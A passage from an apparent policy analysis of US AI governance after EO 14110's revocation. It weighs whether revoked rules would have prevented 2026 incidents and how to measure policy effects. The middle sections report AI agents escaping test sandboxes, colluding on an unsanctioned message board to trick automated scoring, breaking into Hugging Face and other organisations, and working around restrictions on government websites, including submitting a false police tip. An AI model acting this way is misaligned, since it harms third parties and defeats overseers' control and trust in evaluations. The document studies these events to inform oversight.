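CAISI also became more secretive. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement will politicise CAISI's findings, while others hope it will bring CAISI more influence and money.

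On September 29 Trump brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but said it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

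The accord might lead to better audits, but the administration had not explained by November how it would check. The choice of auditor is also a problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose.

Trump signed another order that day telling the government to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". CAISI got its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

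The technical agencies were more productive. In October NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape control, from detection to reporting (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). This returned loss of control to federal work, even though CAISI's mission does not mention it. In November CAISI asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is about measuring *uplift*, the extra help that a person gets from a model compared with other tools, and is open for comment until February 2027.

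Deciding who should act remained the weakest part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Six months later, its list of future work still included clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### Lost capacity and political disagreement

| Date (2026) | Days after Mythos | Step |
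|---|---|---|
| May 5 | 28 | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more companies |
| May 21 | 44 | Trump cancels the signing of the draft order |
| June 2 | 56 | Trump signs EO 14409 |
| August 1 | 116 | Deadline for the voluntary framework |
| September 29 | 175 | Six companies sign the accord |

The framework was finished 116 days after Mythos was announced. Political disagreement alone caused the 12-day delay between the cancelled ceremony and the signing, since the text was ready. Writing the framework and the benchmark took the next 60 days. If lost expertise explained all 60, it would account for about half of the total. It probably explains much less, because the NSA led the benchmark and any government would have needed some weeks to build one.

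It is harder to tell how much of the 44 days before the ceremony officials needed to draft the order and how much they spent disagreeing about whether to have one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted it signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just called for mandatory testing. Sacks opposed even a voluntary process.

A government that took the risk seriously in 2025 could have written the framework before Mythos existed and saved most of the 116 days. CAISI's taskforce already brought the right agencies together, but it had no instruction to plan for a model like Mythos, which was a political choice. Politics also caused some of the loss of capacity, as when the government fired CAISI's director during the response.

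Agency capacity affected the quality of the response more than its speed. A better-staffed CAISI could have tested Mythos and its successors more thoroughly and extended the order's benchmark to biology. A stronger CISA could have helped more organisations fix flaws.

### How long recovery takes

Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The office had about 140 permanent staff and had spent two decades explaining subjects such as nuclear waste and genetic testing to legislators. The Government Accountability Office began a small trial of similar work in 2002 but did not set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019. The law that created the original office was never repealed, so Congress still had the authority to do this work during the more than two decades when it lacked the staff.

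Bank supervision recovered much faster. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks and insures their customers' deposits, had shrunk to about 4,500 employees by 2007. When banks began to fail, it brought back retirees and hired temporary staff, and by the end of 2010 it had more than 8,000 employees. New examiners still needed about four years to qualify.

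More staff would not have been enough to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. The official commission on its causes concluded in 2011 that regulators had ample powers in many areas and chose not to use them. One programme resembled EO 14409. From 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the five largest investment banks under an arrangement they had joined voluntarily. By late September 2008, each of the five had failed, agreed to be sold or become a bank holding company. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then closed the programme and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

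Both cases suggest that expertise returns within a few years if a crisis brings money, but otherwise may not return for decades. They are imperfect guides to AI. Congress abolished the technology office, whereas CAISI never closed. The AI institute was also barely a year old in January 2025, so it had little experience to lose, and the turn did most of its damage by preventing growth.

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date far more quickly than knowledge of banking. An examiner who left in 2000 could still read a balance sheet in 2008, but a specialist who left CAISI in early 2025 would have to relearn much of the job. This reduces the long-term harm from the 2025 departures but increases the harm from a continuing shortage.

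Britain's institute is a more encouraging precedent. The government set up its predecessor, a taskforce, in mid-2023 and hired people from leading AI companies and universities. About eighteen months later, it was testing unreleased models jointly with the Americans. The United States could probably do the same if Congress provided the money, and it can use British methods in the meantime. But at the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would double five times in eighteen months.

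The date of recovery matters a great deal if danger is rising. Suppose the shortage of expertise makes the steadily climbing hazard rate in the earlier illustration 2% higher than it would otherwise be (an invented figure). A shortage lasting the first three years would add about 0.02 percentage points to the ten-year chance of catastrophe, while one lasting the whole decade would add almost 0.2.

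The new Congress could shorten it. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has already asked the incoming Democratic majority to set AI safety standards (Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Standards would give CAISI more work than it could do well on $10 million a year.

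## Whether the revoked rules would have prevented the 2026 incidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers and taken unauthorised actions on real websites. The damage was minor, but in each case an AI system acted outside its developer's control, so the incidents are a concrete test of the claim that revoking EO 14110 removed a useful protection.

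BIS's reporting rule would only have let the government ask questions, so no official could have ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a test. This would have been true even if BIS had finished the rule in 2025, the courts had upheld it, and both companies had been training models above its threshold.

| Incident | Before release? | Report required under the order? | Similar rule in force in 2026? |
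|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Mostly | On the model, yes; on the break-in, only afterwards | Partly, in California |
| OpenAI executives set aside staff warnings | Yes | Only if officials asked the right question | Partly, in California |
| Claude models break into four organisations | Yes | On the models, yes; Anthropic did not know of the break-ins | Partly, in California |
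| Claude acts on government websites | Not always | Probably not in the best-known case | No |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and placed the models in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking anyone and took days to trace the attack to its own tests.

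OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13 to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and names an internal model as the main one involved. A review before release would have come too late for that model.

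Quarterly reporting would also have been too slow. OpenAI would have sent BIS a notice by April 15 and answered the agency's questions about a month later. The next notice would have been due on July 15, with answers in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. Officials would have heard about those signs after the attack, if at all.

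That leaves the answers due in May, which would have included the results of any hacking tests OpenAI had already run and a description of how it protected its models from theft. Those protections guard against intruders, but the failure in July was in containing the models. BIS could also have asked about containment, since the rule let it add questions about safety and reliability. An official concerned by the answer could have called OpenAI or warned other agencies. The government had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, but such controls restrict who may receive a model and would have been a poor way to change how OpenAI ran its tests.

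A similar California rule, in force since January, did not prevent the break-in. It required large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The comparison is imperfect because developers write their own summaries, while BIS would have chosen the questions and could have passed the answers to national-security specialists. KQED explains that California's separate requirement to report incidents did not apply because the break-in injured nobody and the law excludes that kind of safety test.

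### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times first reported this on September 29, and Business Standard also reported it in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

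OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but acknowledged that it had to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a summary on the Chinese technology site DoNews).

A reporting duty looks more useful here than in any of the other cases, because somebody at OpenAI had identified the weakness early enough to fix it. But the duty fell on the company, and the executives who had set the warnings aside would have controlled its answers. BIS would have had to ask whether any staff had objected to the monitoring. If it had, the executives would have had to disclose the emails or risk prosecution for lying to a federal agency. They might even have replied differently to the employees if they had known that the government could later ask about the warnings.

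EO 14110's reporting duty gave employees no way to take their concerns directly to officials. California's whistleblower protections were better on this point and were already in force when the break-in happened, but the two employees are known only to have spoken anonymously to a newspaper.

### The break-ins by Claude models

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the tests took place before deployment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing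 partner had left the environment connected.

Anthropic's first search of 141,000 test-run records missed a fourth case, which the company announced on September 9. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

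Anthropic found these break-ins only when it went looking for them, and OpenAI recognised its own only after the victim had stopped it. Under Biden's order, both companies could have honestly reported everything they knew and still left out the most important facts, because they did not yet know them. An official could at most have asked the companies how they would know if a model got out of a test.

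More official interest in testing might also have created more opportunities for accidents, because developers switch off safeguards for hacking tests and the order specifically called for the results of such tests. Tests can go wrong even when experts run them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute, which is much better funded than CAISI, reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

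### Actions on government websites

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. 杨 mentions more than ten similar incidents at OpenAI, including attempts to break into US government websites.

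In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. The police system marked the tip as spam. Haiku was probably far below Biden's compute threshold, and a reviewer checking whether it could help with weapons would have had no reason to object to its release.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). A duty to tell the victims promptly would have helped, but neither EO 14110 nor the state frontier laws created one.

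### Company disclosures and outside investigations

The companies responded first. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings (*Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). The company also isolated its tests more thoroughly, restricted internet access, added monitoring and paused some training.

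OpenAI allowed the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to study only how the agents behaved during one week in July. Their agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the intruders had got. The investigators knew from OpenAI's presentation that agents had used message boards since May and that the compromise of its internal systems had continued after July 13, but both fell outside the period they could examine. METR and Redwood took no payment, so the limits on their work came from restricted access. Anthropic later offered METR better terms: eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and staff who were free to share confidential information.

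In both cases the company under investigation decided how much the investigators could see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested making such access compulsory, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. EO 14110 had no similar provision.

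### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general used ordinary legal powers. In August a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI demanding openness about the break-in, and the Iowa Attorney General said OpenAI had badly managed a security test. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Both states have Republican attorneys general, so these actions were not simply resistance to Trump's policy.

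California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are general laws that long predate frontier models. In the complaint, Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). He also accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and obstructing his investigation.

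Pusateri answered that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is right that the problem is widespread. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins, and METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in the prompt, to control the models they test. But the fact that other labs have the same problem does not rebut the charge that OpenAI had been warned.

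Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change how OpenAI works. Penalties for 80 incidents would cost the defendants $400,000 in total if a court counted each incident as one violation, but the total could be far larger if it counted each misled customer. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, because a judge could impose a kind of requirement on testing that neither Biden's executive order nor SB 53 contained.

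According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If these figures are right, they are the best evidence from 2026 that a federal duty to answer questions would have given the government new information. But Bonta asked after a famous break-in, when he knew what to look for, and he still complained that the company had sent him mostly public material and redacted messages.

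### What 17 more months of rule-making could have added

The incidents mostly support the view that the turn to AI opportunity changed little, because nearly all of them happened during testing or internal use, a stage that American policy hardly regulated before January 2025. Critics of the turn can reply that EO 14110 was only a first step, and that federal agencies might have gone on to regulate this stage in the roughly 17 months between its revocation and the signing of EO 14409, five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

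Section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers only demands for information. With more time, agencies could have asked better questions under it, but a binding standard for containing models during tests would have needed a different legal power, and probably a new act of Congress. Almost fifteen months after Biden signed the order, BIS had not finished even the reporting rule, and none of the unfinished work that Trump inherited dealt with containment.

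Other governments that kept working on frontier rules had not closed the gap either. The Californian and European laws both make exceptions for testing, and Britain's institute still had no regulatory powers. None of them had the American government's access to secret intelligence or its influence over the developers, but their record suggests that neglect in Washington was not the only cause of the gap.

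Prevention also depended on how officials responded to what they already knew. KQED reports that in April an early Mythos model escaped from a sealed test system after a researcher dared it to, and then went further than the researcher had asked. Anthropic disclosed this in the spring, so officials did not need a reporting duty to learn that a frontier model could escape. A more worried government might have responded by asking every developer how it contained its tests. It is impossible to establish whether a different administration after Biden's would have done so, because nobody had to make those decisions.

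The revoked rules would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in only if four things had happened: officials asked about containment in time, OpenAI gave an informative answer, someone in government saw the problem, and the company acted on the government's advice. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of prevention was about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it was about 41%. The 50% and 80% figures are invented, and the available evidence can't narrow the range much.

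A more attentive government could also have issued voluntary guidance sooner. NIST and two security agencies published their practices for agents that escape control in October 2026, three months after the break-in, which required no new legal power. If they had done so a year earlier, OpenAI's two worried employees could have cited an official standard in their emails, though the company's executives might still have put the release date first.

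## Evidence that could tell the readings apart

Nobody can rerun 2025 and 2026 with EO 14110 in force to find out whether OpenAI would have contained its agents better. Every argument about the opportunity turn has the same problem, because there is no second United States to compare against and the feared catastrophe has not happened.

The absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence either way. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of having none from January 2025 to December 2026 is about 98.1%. If the turn raised that rate by a fifth, the chance is about 97.7%. Useful evidence has to come from events that are much more common than catastrophes but connected with them, such as rushed tests, weakened promises and escaped models.

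### How far an observation should change someone's mind

An observation helps decide between two readings only if it is more likely under one than the other. The *likelihood ratio* here is the probability of the observation if the turn raised risk, divided by its probability if the turn changed little. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, a person multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a ratio of 3 should end at odds of three to one, or a 75% probability that the turn raised risk.

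The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Observation | Probability if the turn raised risk | Probability if it changed little | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the turn raised risk, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts rise | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| A company names federal policy as its reason for weakening a commitment | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Both, if independent | 45% | 8% | 5.6 | 85% |

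The company's document accounts for nearly all the change in how likely each reading is. Rising incident counts barely help tell the readings apart, because people who think the turn changed little also expect incidents to increase as models become more capable and more people use them.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent. Two news stories about one announcement count as one piece of evidence, and a reader who counted them separately would reach 96% instead of 83%.

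In February 2026 Anthropic published a real counterpart to the document in the example, listing the political climate among three reasons for restructuring its safety policy. A likelihood ratio of 5 is probably too high for this statement, because a company that drops a promise has a motive to blame politics even if politics had little to do with it. If the chance of such a statement were 25% under the sceptical reading, the ratio would be 2, and a 50% probability would rise to 67%.

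A company's failure to mention federal policy is also evidence. OpenAI gave other reasons when it revised its framework in April 2025. If the table's figures apply to each company, the chance of this omission is 50% on one reading and 90% on the other, a ratio of 0.56. The two companies' statements together then give the former reading a probability of 74%, or only 57% with the less generous figure of 25%.

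### Eight indicators

One way to choose indicators is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. The researchers then estimated how informative each answer would be about the chance of human extinction. People can use this method even if they disagree about the level of risk, and stating their predictions beforehand makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

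For the opportunity turn, the two main readings suggest the following predictions.

| Indicator | If the turn raised risk | If it changed little | Where data exist | Chief confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' time with a model before release | Shorter after January 2025 | Same trend as before | Developers' safety reports, METR | Pressure to match rivals' releases |
| Share of frontier models that governments test | Falls in 2025, recovers in 2026 | Steady or rising | Statements by CAISI and AISI | Secrecy, and no agreed list of frontier models |
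| Safety's share of staff and computing | Falls faster than before | Same trend as before | Scattered company statements | Companies define safety work differently |
| Direction of changes to safety frameworks | More weakening than before | Same mix as before | Archived versions | New state and EU laws |
| Companies' reasons for weakening a promise | Federal policy | Competition, cost or unclear test results | Announcements, emails, court records | Companies prefer flattering reasons |
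| US–China model gap | Narrows as exported chips come into use | Same trend as before | Epoch AI, CAISI | Smuggling and distillation |
| Reported near misses | Rise faster than use and capability | Rise in line with them | Incident databases, state filings | Changes in reporting |
| Government response time to a new danger | Longer than before the turn, or than in Britain | No longer | Dates of official acts | No two dangers are alike |

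Some of the best public data is on testing time. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the published figures and then spot-checked them.

| Release | Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 | METR | 2 to 3 weeks |
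| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures do not show that testing got shorter after January 2025. METR had only six days with o1-preview while EO 14110 was in force, and its longest window came seven months after the order was revoked. In contrast, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by April 2025. Even if that is right, much of the drop in testing time came before the turn, and City AM links it to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

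The number of days is also an imperfect measure of how much testers learn. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the right experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a week of testing in 2026 may reveal less than a week in 2024. Testing time could therefore stay flat while testers learn less.

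Changes to safety frameworks are easier to count. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This does not strongly support the critics, because the share was 82% in the only revision before the turn, Anthropic's of October 2024, and about 73% in the eleven later revisions together.

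On this comparison, developers became slightly less likely to weaken their commitments after January 2025. But if Anthropic's 2024 revision is compared only with the company's February 2026 rewrite, the share of changes that weakened commitments rises from 82% to 93%. One revision from before the turn is too little evidence for either conclusion. The counts also give a small change in wording the same weight as a dropped promise to pause.

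Safety's share of staff and computing is hard to measure. A company that doubles its safety team while tripling its total staff has cut safety's share of staff by a third, even though more people work on safety. Headcounts are also less informative as AI does more of the research. Computing used for safety might be a better measure, but a company can count the same training run as either safety work or product development.

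Government response time depends on which act counts as the response. For Mythos, the response could be CAISI's new testing agreements, which came after 28 days, or the deadline for the voluntary framework, which fell after 116. Semafor reported that Trump raised the possibility of further controls after the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and a generous definition of a response could include that too. The Biden administration never faced a comparable event, so Britain is the more useful comparison.

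### Why incident counts mislead

A rise in reported incidents may mean that each use of AI has become more dangerous, that people use AI more, or that they report more of what goes wrong. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate these causes with methods that epidemiologists use when they cannot count every case. This is manageable for self-driving cars, because California makes companies report both collisions and miles driven, but nobody has a comparable measure of use for frontier models.

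For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source programs as a rough measure of use. The database they studied recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month from February to September 2025, the highest rate in the study period, but after they adjusted for the spread of the tools and for media attention, the risk was back near its long-run average. They could not tell whether deepfakes had become less risky or whether the popularity measure had grown faster than use.

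Counts of loss-of-control incidents have an even bigger reporting problem. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 such incidents. If a new law made every developer disclose all of them, the public count could triple within a month even if the models behaved no worse. An index based on public reports would then make the better disclosure policy look like the worse one.

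### Before-and-after studies

An *interrupted time series* measures something regularly before and after a dated event and checks whether the trend changes. In its simplest form, researchers fit the equation

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where y is the indicator, t is time and T is the date of the policy. D is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The number b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump at T, and d is any change in the slope. If y were the number of days outsiders get to test a model, a negative c would mean that testing time dropped when the policy changed.

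Researchers can call c and d effects of the policy only if they assume that the old trend would otherwise have continued. That assumption is doubtful for January 20, 2025, because DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump revoked EO 14110. The Republican platform had also promised the revocation in July 2024, so a developer could have adjusted its plans before the election or the inauguration. Each leading company releases only a few major models a year, so a study might have ten or twenty observations on each side of the date.

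Abraham and colleagues applied a simpler version to 22 laws, company policies and other events meant to reduce deepfakes. They compared the adjusted risk in the three months before and after each event, and also grouped some events into waves and compared six-month periods. The wave of October 2023, when Biden signed EO 14110, had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, since deepfakes were a minor part of the order and a few months gives agencies little time to act.

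Another result shows how easily the method can mislead. Risk showed a sharp and statistically significant rise after Facebook launched a deepfake-detection contest in December 2019. The contest is unlikely to have caused the rise. More probably, deepfakes were already spreading, or people were looking harder for them.

Zhu's data allow a similar comparison before and after January 1, 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring developers to justify changes to their frameworks. Zhu checked whether a reader of each company's own summary could tell which commitments had changed and in which direction. The reader could not tell for 60% of changes before that date and 67% afterwards. But only three revisions fall on one side of the date and five on the other, and Zhu does not claim that the law had any effect.

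### Comparing companies under different laws

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by comparing companies that a law covers with companies that it doesn't. Suppose testing time fell from 20 days to 10 at companies that lost a legal duty, and from 20 to 14 at companies that never had it. The second group's six-day drop had other causes, such as competition, so the estimated effect of losing the duty is the four-day difference between the two drops. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

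Comparing developers covered by a law with developers outside it can show the law's effect only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it. EO 14110 is a poor subject for such a study because its reporting duty covered almost no released models. Developers just below its compute threshold would also be an unreliable comparison group, since they could have chosen the size of their training runs partly to avoid the rule.

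Researchers could get better evidence from state laws. They could compare companies above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, or check whether practices change when New York's law takes effect and when Illinois begins to require audits. If these state duties clearly improve testing, it becomes more plausible that losing the federal duty did harm, while if they change nothing, the sceptics' case gets stronger.

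Such a study could still fail for several reasons. Few frontier developers are near the revenue threshold, and the larger ones get more attention from journalists and have more money for safety. A company usually has one safety framework for the whole world, so comparing its conduct in California and Texas would be pointless. Smaller companies may also copy practices that the law requires only of larger ones, in which case the difference between the groups would understate the law's effect.

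### Documents and interviews

Political scientists use documents and interviews to work out how people reached a particular decision, a method called *process tracing*. If the turn made developers less careful, someone at one of these companies probably argued after January 2025 that a test was no longer needed because the government would not ask for the result. An email making that argument would be much better evidence than any statistical trend. A thorough search of several companies' records that found no such argument would count heavily against the critics.

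This approach assumes that the records are reasonably complete and that people know and report their real reasons. Public announcements are a weak source for those reasons, because a company that doesn't mention a weakened commitment will not explain why it weakened it. In Zhu's study, companies' own summaries did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. Zhu does not infer that anyone hid the changes on purpose, and language models did much of the coding, without an independent human check.

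Internal messages from before a decision are more reliable than explanations given afterwards. OpenAI executives reportedly replied to worried employees by talking about meeting release dates. That fits commercial pressure better than federal policy, though a single exchange cannot show how the executives would have acted if the government had been watching. California's lawsuit may make more messages public. Researchers would also need records from companies that have not had a public failure. Otherwise they would study only the decisions that went wrong.

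All three kinds of study measure effects on conduct. Even if someone proved that the turn cut outside testing by four days, it would remain unclear how much this raised the chance of a catastrophe.

### Expert surveys and forecasts

Expert judgement is the usual way to fill that gap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for a project at MIT. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. If organisations and governments took no further measures, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 in 18 of 24 risk categories.

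The survey's definition of catastrophe is much broader than mass death or lasting loss of human control. It includes financial losses of more than $100 billion and comparable damage to democracy or privacy. The chances for the 18 categories cannot be added up, because one disaster could belong to several. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with proven forecasting records. They rated only the categories they knew well, and they may be especially worried about those.

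The experts first answered in September 2025, eight months after the revocation, so there is no round from before it to compare. Even an earlier round would not isolate the turn's effect, because an unconditional forecast reflects everything that affects risk. Forecasts might have risen between rounds simply because models improved.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to estimate the risks if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. The average estimated chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. For competitive dynamics (races that lead to the release of unsafe systems), it fell from about 17% to 7%. These experts evidently think policy can make a large difference.

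However, the researchers described these efforts only briefly, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies. Few participants probably imagined only the reporting rule that Trump revoked. If the policies lost in the turn would have achieved a tenth of the improvement for dangerous capabilities, the turn added about one percentage point to the five-year risk. If they would have achieved a hundredth, it added about a tenth of a point. The survey data can't show which fraction is more accurate.

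Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel survey from May and June 2026 that used a far stricter definition of catastrophe. An event counted only if AI caused it and it killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 5% if it is rapid.

These forecasts are conditional on the pace of progress, not on policy, but they could help estimate the turn's effect on risk. If the turn made rapid progress two percentage points more likely, then, leaving aside any effect on safeguards, it added 0.02 × (5% − 1%), or 0.08 of a percentage point, to the chance of catastrophe by 2050. The panel's first survey took place in the summer of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, so its results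 cannot show how opinion changed when the turn began.

The most useful forecast about policy concerns biology. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

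The experts therefore judged that the safeguards would remove nearly 90% of the added risk. The Action Plan favoured stricter DNA screening, but it also supported open-weight models, and the forecasters' scenario required frontier models to be closed. The experts were also judging a complete package of safeguards, whereas the turn changed each part only slightly. They underestimated how fast AI would improve, since most thought it would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

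The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting as an academic exercise but questions whether the specific estimates cited in policy debates are justified. This objection is strongest against estimates of the absolute level of risk, since nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction. It is weaker against a judgement that one safeguard matters more than another, which can rest on evidence about how people obtain DNA or evade a model's filters.

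Forecasts that depend on a policy can also mislead about the policy's effect. Suppose a panel estimates the chance of catastrophe if Congress passes a strict AI law in 2027 and if it does not. Congress may be most likely to pass one after a terrible accident, so forecasters could reasonably give a higher risk for the world with the law, even if they think the law would help. To avoid this, they should assume that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. A panel could assess EO 14110 in the same way, by assuming that a coin toss in January 2025 decided whether it stayed in force.
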